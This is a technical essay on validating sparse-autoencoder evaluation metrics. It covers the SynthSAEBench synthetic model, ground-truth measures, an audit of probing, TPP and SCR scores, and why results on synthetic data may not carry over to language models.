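$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = FF^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\delta), \qquad z_i = \mathbf{1}\left[g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)\right]$$

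Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$. The matrix $F$ has 25 columns of random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each column acts like a hidden theme that makes some features more likely to fire and others less likely. The vector $\delta$ brings every score's variance up to 1. With these settings, the correlation between two scores is weak, typically about 0.05 in either direction.

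The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. It arranges the 10,880 most common features into 128 trees, each with a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The most common of these features are the roots, and the remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of any parent can fire. If several would, the program keeps one at random. These rules would make features at the lower levels fire far too rarely, so the program raises their initial rates.

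A feature that fires gets a strength

$$c_i = z_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

where $\mu_i$ declines from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest and $\sigma_i$ is usually around 0.5. The program then multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength and divides by the parent's mean strength, so that a strong "dog" comes with a strong "golden retriever". A child therefore ends up about as strong as its parent, give or take a tenth or so. That is close to the equal-strength case in which absorption costs an SAE nothing in reconstruction, so the synthetic model is a hard test in this respect.

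Finally, the program adds everything up:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b$$

The offset $b$ is the same for every sample. On average 34 features are active and the activation has a length of 28, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160M. The SAE receives only $a$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training it with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. They gave it fewer latents than there are features because they expect the same to be true of SAEs on language models. About 25 of the 34 active features come from the 4,096 most common.

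### Two measures of known quality

GT-MCC compares directions. If $w_j$ are the SAE's $L$ decoder directions, scaled to unit length, then

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \left| w_j^\top d_i \right|$$

where $M$ is the one-to-one matching of latents to features that makes the sum as large as possible. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds it. A perfect dictionary scores 1. A dictionary of random directions would score at most about 0.15 here, for the same geometric reason that neighbouring features overlap by that much.

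GT-F1 compares firing. For each latent, one takes the true feature whose direction is most similar to the latent's decoder direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The latent's F1 score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and GT-F1 is the average over latents. In SynthSAEBench this step doesn't use the one-to-one matching, so two latents can claim the same feature. A separate uniqueness score reports how often that happens.

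The absorption example from the previous section shows how these measures behave. In that example, a third of the samples are zero, a third are $p$ and a third are $p + c$. The false dictionary replaces $c$ with $q = (p+c)/\sqrt{2}$.

| | True dictionary $\{p, c\}$ | False dictionary $\{p, q\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| Average L0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| GT-MCC | 1 | 0.85 |
| GT-F1 | 1 | 0.83 |
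| Accuracy of a probe for $p$, one latent | 1 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of a probe for $p$, two latents | 1 | 1 |

GT-MCC is the average of 1 for the latent $p$ and 0.707 for $q$ matched with $c$. For GT-F1, the false dictionary's first latent fires only when the parent appears alone. Its precision is 1 and its recall 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3. The latent $q$ fires exactly when $c$ is present and scores 1, which brings the average to 0.83. (Since $q$ is equally similar to $p$ and $c$, a program without one-to-one matching might pair it with $p$ instead, and the average would drop to 0.67.)

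A sparse probe for $p$ classifies two thirds of the samples correctly with either latent alone. With both, it classifies every sample correctly by checking whether either one fires. Two-latent probing therefore can't detect the error in the dictionary, although measures that use the true features do.

### Explained variance

Explained variance is easy to check this way, because it needs no labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures on SynthSAEBench-16k with five random seeds each. These are the averages at an L0 of 25:

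| Architecture | Explained variance | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| Standard (ReLU with an L1 penalty) | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

The standard deviation across seeds is below 0.005 everywhere in the table, so differences between seeds can't explain the larger gaps. Matching Pursuit reconstructs best, but its latents are the worst classifiers of the true features. Matryoshka has the best latents but ranks second to last on reconstruction. Explained variance has a rank correlation of 0 with GT-MCC and −0.3 with GT-F1. Five architectures are far too few to estimate a correlation reliably, but explained variance would have been a poor way to choose among these five.

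Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced the Matching Pursuit result to superposition. They varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features, so fewer dimensions meant more overlap between feature directions. More overlap lowered the explained variance of every architecture except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. They attribute this to the encoder selecting latents one at a time, which lets it exploit accidental overlaps between directions and build a good approximation from latents that don't correspond to the features in the sample. An ordinary encoder selects all its latents at once, so it has less freedom to do this.

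The activations contained the information needed to do better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes on them, using the true firings as labels, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of failure on much simpler data. Their features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlations and an average of 20 active per sample. To give the SAEs the best chance, they matched the settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

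When the features' firing rates ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. When every feature fired at the same rate, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three of 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance.

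The firing rates in the first experiment partly explain this. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it fires. The rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of firings, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could miss the rarest half and lose almost no explained variance. Whether that is a serious failure depends on whether one cares about rare features, and a count of recovered features weights all features equally. This explanation doesn't apply to the experiment with equal rates, which has no rare features.

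TopK's near-perfect score largely answers the concern that the test was unreasonably hard, at least for equal rates, since the features must have been recoverable. The concern arises because, in 100 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour overlaps with it by more than 0.35, over twice the figure for SynthSAEBench. Deng and colleagues had also warned that sparse data starts to look like plain Gaussian noise when the features far outnumber the dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to reconstruct the data in some other way.

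These experiments support two different complaints about explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can have a respectable value without having found the features, and the Matching Pursuit result shows that the worse SAE can have the higher value. A metric with only the first fault would still be useful for ranking SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues' own results include an example. They also trained their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, at two sparsity settings, and presented the results as confirmation that SAEs can reconstruct well and recover little. Yet explained variance and their measure of recovery rank those eight SAEs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and only one pair of neighbours swapped. Explained variance looks like an excellent metric for ranking these eight, but none of them is a Matching Pursuit SAE.

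Matryoshka SAEs ranked last for feature recovery in one group's runs on SynthSAEBench but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. The two groups measured recovery differently and used different training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also modified the Matryoshka loss to revive dead latents and tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data. Tests on a synthetic model therefore measure the quality of particular trained SAEs, and it is risky to generalize the results to an SAE design.

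### The audit of probing, TPP and SCR

Most SAEBench scores need labelled tasks, so testing them takes more work. Chanin tested them in the May 2026 audit, using SynthSAEBench-16k. The panel has 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering the five architectures in the table above at seven levels of L0 from 15 to 45. Chanin also made a perfect oracle, whose decoder directions are the 4,096 most common true features and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. The oracle scores 1 on both GT-MCC and GT-F1, so it should rank at or near the top on any sound metric. Three deliberately broken SAEs should rank at or near the bottom. Two have random weights, and the third is a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among its latents.

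Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features, so these are "within reach" of the SAE and the remaining 12,288 are not. Tasks about features beyond reach serve as a negative control. If scores on these tasks rise and fall with the quality of the SAE, the metric is probably measuring something other than what its designers intended.

Sparse probing uses 92 yes-or-no tasks. The simplest test whether a particular feature is firing. Others test for a combination, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Chanin included combinations because a human concept, such as "is the letter L", may not correspond to a single feature. Some combinations pair a feature within reach with one beyond it. Each task has up to 1,024 training samples and 3,000 test samples, balanced between yes and no, drawn from a pool of 60,000 activations. The rarest features would fire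 only about 30 times in that pool, so some of the negative controls probably rest on few positive examples.

For TPP, groups of four sibling features replace the professions. The 60 groups come from the lowest level of the trees, with 30 within reach and 30 beyond it. The probes and the ablation work as they do for the professions.

For SCR, the wanted and unwanted concepts are features from different trees, so they can occur together or apart. The spoiled probe is trained on samples with both concepts or neither. Chanin required at least 100 samples of each of the four combinations of present and absent, which left 9, 11 and 12 usable pairs in three random draws. Some pairs use an either-or combination of two features in place of a single feature. Features beyond reach occur together too rarely to meet the sample requirement, so SCR has no negative control.

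These are the rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs, except for the TPP rows at $N = 500$, which probably use only the 15 SAEs with an L0 of 15, 25 or 45:

| Score and task | With GT-MCC | With GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, $k = 16$: one feature, within reach | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, $k = 16$: combination, within reach | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Probing, $k = 16$: combination, partly within reach | +0.82 | +0.46 |
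| Probing, $k = 16$: one feature, beyond reach | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| Probing, $k = 16$: combination, beyond reach | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| TPP, $N = 10$: within reach | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N = 10$: beyond reach | +0.42 | −0.03 |
| TPP, $N = 500$: within reach | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, $N = 500$: beyond reach | +0.71 | +0.25 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Correlations measured on 35 SAEs are imprecise. If we treat the SAEs as independent draws, a measured correlation of +0.49 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.7, and one of −0.03 with values from about −0.4 to 0.3.

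Sparse probing tracks GT-MCC best, with a clearly positive correlation on all three kinds of task within or partly within reach and a weak one on the tasks beyond reach. Chanin treats $k = 16$ as the standard setting here, although SAEBench's headline scores use $k$ of 1, 2 and 5. The result also holds at $k = 1$, where the three correlations are +0.70, +0.48 and +0.55 on the smaller set of 15 SAEs.

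For single features, the correlation is higher when the probe uses one latent (+0.70) or four (+0.76) than when it uses 16 (+0.49). The absorption example suggests that this is because a probe that combines many latents can reassemble a feature the SAE has split up or absorbed, so the damage no longer lowers the score. At $k = 16$, almost every trained SAE has an accuracy above 0.99 on these tasks, while their GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. The ranking then depends on differences of a fraction of a percentage point, and a better SAE can score only slightly higher.

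TPP fails at $N = 10$, Chanin's standard setting. It has no visible relation to GT-MCC on features within reach, and SAEs with a better GT-F1 tend to score worse on TPP. It correlates more with GT-MCC on features beyond reach, where there should be no relation. Chanin interprets this to mean that TPP responds to some mixing between features that the SAE represents and features it doesn't.

The negative control tests whether TPP predicts quality for a reason that researchers understand. A correlation of +0.71 with GT-MCC on tasks beyond reach would make TPP a decent predictor of quality on this panel, but nobody would understand why, and the relation might vanish as soon as the SAEs or the data changed. That is a serious problem for a metric meant to be used where researchers can't check it.

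SCR is the most instructive case because it nearly passes. At $N = 10$, it correlates with both GT-MCC and GT-F1, unlike single-feature probing at $k = 16$. Rank correlation alone would have made SCR look trustworthy, but it scores the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Someone who used SCR to improve SAEs might make progress for a while and then reject an ideal one.

The sign of the relation also depends on how many latents one zeroes. The correlation with GT-MCC is +0.65 at $N = 10$, −0.31 at $N = 50$ and −0.64 at $N = 500$, so with enough latents zeroed the better SAEs score lower. One possible reason, which the audit doesn't test, is that zeroing 500 of 4,096 latents removes far more than the unwanted feature. An SAE that keeps the wanted feature in a single latent loses it entirely if that latent is among the 500, while a messier SAE still has copies in other latents. The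 correlation also varies with the batch size used to train the internal probe. On one of the random draws, and with the oracle and the broken SAEs included, the correlation at $N = 10$ was +0.79 with batches of 16 samples and +0.54 with batches of 64.

### What it took to pass

Chanin counted a metric as successful if it tracked either GT-MCC or GT-F1, reasoning that they capture different aspects of quality. That reasoning has some merit, but the rule gives every metric two chances to succeed, and the two measures disagree systematically. In the table of architectures, Matching Pursuit scores higher than the standard SAE on GT-MCC but lower on GT-F1. The measures also respond differently to L0. An SAE that fires more latents per sample detects more of a feature's appearances but also produces more false positives. These lower GT-F1 but don't affect GT-MCC, which depends only on directions.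 Raising L0 from 20 to 25 increased GT-MCC for all five architectures, while GT-F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.73 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

L0 is one of the two things that vary across Chanin's panel, so any score that tends to rise with L0 will correlate somewhat positively with GT-MCC, even if it has nothing to do with the features. Accuracy with 16 latents may well rise with L0, since a denser SAE has more active latents for the probe to use. The audit doesn't report correlations among SAEs with the same L0, which would help show whether accuracy tracks the features or only L0. If a metric had to agree with both measures, probing for single features at $k = 16$ would fail, and probing for combinations would still pass.

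The SAE with the shuffled decoder shows that a metric can pass the either-or rule and still miss a broken SAE. Shuffling moves each direction to the wrong latent but leaves the set of directions unchanged, so GT-MCC, which is computed from the best matching, stays the same. Sparse probing uses only the encoder's output, so its score doesn't change either. The two metrics therefore agree, even though the SAE is useless for reconstruction. GT-F1 would drop, because each latent would be scored against a feature that it doesn't detect.

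On tasks beyond reach, probing also clearly correlates negatively with GT-F1 (−0.53 for combinations), though the control should show no correlation. Perhaps SAEs whose latents fire too easily carry more stray information about features they don't represent, which would help the probe and hurt GT-F1. Chanin's conclusion that probing is reasonably well calibrated refers to GT-MCC.

Autointerp, RAVEL and sae-probes, three of the six scores in the audit, have no synthetic validation. Autointerp requires text for a language model to describe, and RAVEL requires a language model whose completions can change. Sae-probes, which Chanin recommends as the most reliable of the six, differs from ordinary sparse probing in its 113 text datasets and its cross-validated penalty. The synthetic test, as Chanin describes it, trains a plain logistic probe on the $k$ selected latents, and Chanin doesn't mention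 a cross-validated penalty. The test therefore supports the general idea of probing with a few latents, while the case for sae-probes over ordinary sparse probing comes from its behaviour on real SAEs.

Chanin is the only author of the audit, the first author of *SynthSAEBench*, and a co-author of *SAEBench* and of the papers that named absorption and hedging. There is no sign that this biased the results, and advising people to stop using two scores from one's own benchmark suite is not self-serving. But the audit is less independent because the same researcher helped decide what realistic features look like and then chose the SAEs, the tasks and the rule for passing. The code and the SAEs are public, so others could repeat the work with different choices. Korznikov and colleagues, none of whom worked on *SynthSAEBench*, ran their own SAEs on it but reported only explained variance and recovery.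 They did not test probing, TPP or SCR.

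## Why a pass on synthetic data may not carry over

Sparse probing did reasonably well in Chanin's audit, at least when GT-MCC is the standard. To conclude that probing also ranks SAEs correctly on Gemma-2-2B, one needs four premises:

1. On the synthetic panel, SAEs that recover more of the known features get higher scores.
2. The SAEs one wants to compare differ from each other in the same ways as the SAEs in the panel.
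3. Gemma-2-2B's activations arise as the synthetic ones do, as sums of a few fixed directions with similar statistics.
4. The labels in real tasks relate to the model's features as the synthetic labels relate to the synthetic features.

If all four premises hold, the metric should work about as well on Gemma-2-2B as it did on the panel. If one is false, the metric may still work, but the synthetic result is weaker evidence that it does. A false premise matters most when it affects some SAEs' scores more than others, because an error that lowers every score equally doesn't change the ranking.

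The audit tests only the first premise, and its result depends on which SAEs are in the panel. For TPP on features within reach, the correlation with GT-MCC is −0.03 across the 35 trained SAEs but +0.18 when the perfect oracle and the broken SAEs are included. Researchers mostly need to tell working SAEs apart, which is harder than telling a working SAE from a broken one.

### Trained encoders and decoders improve together

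Sparse probing uses only the encoder's output and GT-MCC uses only the decoder's directions, yet their correlation across the panel is as high as +0.87. They correlate because training adjusts an SAE's encoder and decoder to reduce the same reconstruction error. As a result, a latent that adds a feature's direction usually also fires when that feature is present.

Chanin broke this link on a real model by shuffling the decoder directions among the 16,000 latents of the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin then ran all six scores three times each, using fewer tasks or latents than usual for some scores to save computing time.

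| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The probing and autointerp scores stayed the same because they depend only on when the latents fire. RAVEL, SCR and TPP fell because they depend on what a latent adds to the activation. Some of the 0.042 drop in TPP could be noise, since its standard deviation over three runs on the original SAE was 0.029, though Chanin counts the drop as a clear detection.

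Sae-probes, the metric Chanin's audit recommends most, gave a full score to an SAE with a shuffled decoder, while the two metrics the audit advises against both dropped to about zero. A researcher who reported only sae-probes would not detect a broken decoder. Reporting explained variance as well would solve this, because an SAE with a shuffled decoder can't reconstruct its input.

Shuffling also leaves GT-MCC unchanged, so it can't weaken the correlation between probing accuracy and GT-MCC. Replacing the decoder with random directions would weaken it, because GT-MCC would fall to about 0.15 while probing accuracy stayed the same. So probing accuracy tracked GT-MCC on the panel only because encoder quality and decoder quality were correlated across the panel's trained SAEs.

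Like randomizing the decoder, a sensible design change can affect an SAE's encoder and decoder unequally. For example, a researcher might keep a trained decoder but replace the encoder with a slower search for the best set of latents. GT-MCC would stay the same because the decoder hasn't changed, but probing accuracy might rise or fall. The panel has no pair of SAEs that differ in this way, so we can't use it to tell whether to trust probing in that comparison.

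### Closer and more distant comparisons

The panel's SAEs also vary a lot in quality. Researchers often compare SAEs that are much more alike, such as two settings of one design. Suppose that a metric's score is the SAE's true quality plus independent noise. If quality has a standard deviation of $s$ across the SAEs and the noise has a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation between score and quality is

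$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.82 on the panel implies that $e$ is about 0.7 times $s$. If the SAEs to be compared vary only a quarter as much in quality and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to about 0.34. The metric hasn't become any worse in this example, but it is now a poor way to choose between SAEs. (This treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one, which is good enough for an illustration.)

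Some other comparisons involve SAEs outside the panel's range. Every SAE in the panel has 4,096 latents, or about five per dimension of the activation, and an L0 between 15 and 45. The Gemma Scope SAE in the shuffling test has an L0 of about 125, and the 65,000-latent version has 28 latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues similarly criticize earlier synthetic tests for typically using an expansion factor of about two, when SAEs in practice use 32 to 256. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so a metric that responds to only one of these faults could appear valid at a single width but mislead when widths differ.

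Using the metric will also change which SAEs researchers compare. If they keep the designs that score well on sparse probing, later candidates will increasingly be ones that raise the score by any means, including means unrelated to the features. Nobody had selected the panel's 35 SAEs this way.

### Changing the synthetic model

To test whether a metric depends on the details of the data, Chanin repeated the validation on three altered versions of the synthetic model. In the first, the strengths of active features varied 2.5 times as much. In the second, features fired half as often, and in the third, 1.5 times as often. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with GT-MCC among the trained SAEs.

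| Score | Standard model | More varied strengths | Half as often | 1.5 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, $k = 16$: one feature, within reach | +0.49 | +0.90 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| TPP, $N = 10$: beyond reach | +0.42 | +0.90 | +0.60 | +1.00 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | +0.65 | +0.90 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

SCR's rank correlation with SAE quality ranges from +0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the model, which Chanin concludes is far more than the random choice of tasks can explain. But the altered models have only five trained SAEs each, against 35 for the standard one. If a score had nothing to do with quality, its rank correlation over five SAEs would still have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5-1}$, or 0.5. Even if SCR's true correlation were 0.65 in every version, both observed values would be only about one standard error away, by a common approximation that is rough for so few SAEs. So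 the experiment leaves open whether SCR's validity depends on the data.

The zero for probing is just as uncertain, and it could well be a failure of calibration. Chanin says it isn't, and attributes it to GT-MCC not steadily rising or falling with L0 in the model where features fire half as often. But if GT-MCC changes direction as L0 rises and probing accuracy doesn't, accuracy is following L0 instead of quality. The standard panel can't rule this out, because GT-MCC there mostly rises with L0 or levels off.

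The negative control result also changed. With the oracle and the broken SAEs included, probing for single features beyond an SAE's reach had a correlation of +0.23 with GT-MCC on the standard model. This rose to +0.67 with more varied strengths and to +0.73 with features firing more often. Chanin suggests that when these features fire often enough, a probe can detect them indirectly, through latents for correlated features. That would explain the second rise but not the first, since varying the strengths doesn't make features fire more often. Because probing passes this control at one setting and apparently fails it at another, the control is weak evidence about a language model, where nobody knows which setting applies.

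The ranking of SAE designs by known quality can also change with the synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that Matryoshka SAEs generally remained best at recovering features, and Matching Pursuit SAEs best at reconstruction, when they changed correlation, hierarchy and firing rates. But when they made feature strengths vary widely, the standard ReLU design had the best GT-MCC, although it had the worst on the standard model at an L0 of 25. To be correct in both settings, a metric would need to rank Matryoshka SAEs first in one and ReLU SAEs first in the other.

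Superposition is a setting where the synthetic model is probably harsher than a large language model. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the typical overlap between a direction and its closest neighbour is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}}$$

(The approximation in *SynthSAEBench* lacks the 2, but the paper's exact figures agree with this version.) The overlap is about 0.15 in the synthetic model. With 6,000 dimensions it would be only 0.1, even for ten trillion features. Matching Pursuit SAEs exploited these overlaps, so explained variance may be a better guide in large models, where they are smaller, than the synthetic results suggest.

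### Features that are circles

All of these variations still assume that each feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could split into independent parts, and breeds of dog into parts that never occur together.

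Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle, as did the months. Intervention experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for arithmetic on days and months, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

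Let the seven days of the week be equally spaced points on a circle, with Monday at $(1, 0)$. One SAE could have four latents, pointing along the positive and negative halves of the two axes. Another could have seven, each pointing at a different day and firing only on that day. Both reconstruct every day exactly.

| | Four latents (axes) | Seven latents (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | 1.86 | 1 |
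| Days that a probe can identify from one latent | 3 | 7 |
| Days that a probe can identify from two latents | 7 | 7 |

With four latents, a threshold on a single latent can pick out only Monday, Wednesday or Saturday, because each of these lies furthest along one of the half-axes. The SAE with seven latents therefore scores better on sparse probing at $k = 1$, and also on L0. But if the model does arithmetic by moving around the circle, the four latents describe the variables it uses, while the seven don't show that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. In this example, sparse probing's bias towards separate days disappears at $k = 2$.

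The synthetic measures of quality are also hard to apply here, because the true feature is a plane and no pair of axes in it is more correct than another. If a researcher recorded one pair as the true directions, an SAE that had learned the same plane with axes turned by 45 degrees would get a GT-MCC of 0.71 instead of 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features like these to their model, but note that evaluating SAEs on them is difficult.

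The seven latents might not be wrong. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model uses the space between the days. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved a weekday's activation around it at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The model was also least sensitive to small disturbances at seven places, one for each day.

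If the ring represented continuous time, late Monday should lie part of the way towards Tuesday. Clock times shifted the activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activations along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted. Moving them in a different direction, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

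On this evidence, an SAE with one latent per day describes what Llama-3.1-8B represents well, and sparse probing is not biased in scoring such an SAE higher. The seven latents leave out the order of the days around the circle, which could still matter for arithmetic. The result also may not extend to other concepts, and it varied with depth. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

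### Many latents for one curved feature

Concepts such as temperature and colour are better candidates for continuous features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for both form curved lines or surfaces, called manifolds, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations between the average positions for different values, the model's outputs changed smoothly.

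An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of latents that all fire together, as the axes do for the circle, or cover it with many latents that each fire on a small part, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In their experiments, SAEs mixed the two. Some latents fired broadly and others narrowly, and many were redundant.

The number of latents an SAE uses to represent a feature could bias SCR. Suppose the unwanted signal is a person's age, which one SAE represents with three latents and another with 40. Zeroing ten latents removes all of the signal from the first SAE but only part of it from the second, while zeroing 50 removes all of it from both. The ranking would then depend on $N$, the number of latents zeroed, even if both SAEs represented age equally accurately. Autointerp could instead favor the SAE with more latents, because a judge can easily use a description like "temperatures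 near freezing", but a latent that represents one axis of a temperature curve makes sense only together with the others.

Tiling also uses up latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how to share $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, the best SAE minimises

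$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

One latent is enough for an ordinary one-direction feature, and adding a second doesn't reduce the loss further. With a manifold, each added latent may keep reducing the loss a little by covering another part of the manifold. If the manifold is common enough, adding another latent for it can reduce the loss more than adding a first latent for a rare feature.

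To see when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, an SAE with 1,000 times as many latents would find only about 316 times as many features. In a simulation with one manifold among ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

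Explained variance would keep improving in such an SAE while the dictionary gained few new features. Autointerp would be even more misleading because it samples latents at random. About 97% of the sampled latents would come from the single manifold, and if each tile had a clear description, the SAE would score very well. A researcher might conclude that the SAE had found 100 million interpretable features.

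Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. They also found that SAEs stopped tiling early when points varied in their distance from the centre of the manifold as well as in their position along it. If real features vary in strength in this way, the problem may be small.

### Activations as mixtures

A more radical alternative drops the idea that concepts are directions from a common origin. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, start from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of certain vectors, with positive weights that add up to one, and the model adds up the outputs of its heads:

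$$x = \sum_h \sum_i w_{hi} v_{hi}, \qquad w_{hi} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{hi} = 1$$

The vectors $v_{hi}$ act as landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals or "brown" among colours. The possible mixtures of one head's landmarks form a convex shape with flat sides, and the sum of several such shapes is called a Minkowski sum. A concept is a region of one of these shapes. Because the weights in a mixture add up to one, raising one landmark's weight lowers the total weight of the others, whereas features in SynthSAEBench mostly turn on and off independently.

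An SAE could fail sparse probing here even if it has recovered exactly what the model uses. Suppose a head mixes black and white with weights $1 - w$ and $w$, and "grey" is the region where $w$ is near one half. An SAE that has found both landmarks exactly gives a probe the numbers $1 - w$ and $w$. A linear probe can use them to separate light from dark, but no weighting of them picks out the middle, so the SAE would fail the task for "grey".

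Another SAE might do better by having an extra latent for grey. A single ReLU latent can't fire only on grey, because its activation can't rise and then fall again along the line from black to white. In a TopK SAE, however, only the k largest activations are kept, and a latent for grey can be among them in the middle of the line but not at the ends. TopK SAEs might then score higher on sparse probing than ReLU or JumpReLU SAEs for reasons unrelated to how well each had recovered the landmarks.

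Fel and colleagues' evidence comes from DINO, a model trained on images. Language models also use attention, so the argument about weighted averages applies to them, but their activations include other contributions that aren't averages of this kind. The third premise might fail in this way, but this is not yet known.

### Tokens that depend on each other

SynthSAEBench draws each activation independently, whereas a language model processes text in order. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that up to 80% of an activation's variance can be predicted from the preceding 500 tokens. Activations also effectively occupy more dimensions later in the text, so later tokens seem to carry more information than earlier ones.

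A TopK SAE can use the same number of latents on every token, while a BatchTopK SAE can use more on later tokens. Sae-probes uses only the last token of a text, where TopK's fixed limit is likely to hurt most. Ordinary sparse probing averages over the whole text. The two probing methods could rank TopK and BatchTopK differently, and no test on independent samples would reveal the difference.

Autointerp may underrate latents that respond to context. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an experiment that joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a letter by Charles Darwin. Some latents from one text continued to fire in the next. If the model retains the earlier subject, those latents are correct. But a judge who sees only a short passage from the later text cannot guess that a biology latent is firing. Autointerp would give such a latent a low score and rank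 it below one that responds to a particular word.

### From synthetic labels to human ones

A proxy metric needs labels even when the activations are ideal. In the synthetic tasks, each label is an exact function of up to three true features. Human labels contain mistakes and may not correspond to any small set of features.

Random mistakes matter less than one might expect. If a fraction $\eta$ of test labels are wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of $a$ will have a measured accuracy of

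$$a' = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,a$$

If a random 5% of labels are wrong, every difference between SAEs' scores shrinks by a tenth, but their order stays the same on average. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can change the order. If a program labelled biographies by searching for job titles, it would miss a nurse whose biography never uses the word "nurse". An SAE with a latent for that word would then score higher than one with a latent for the profession.

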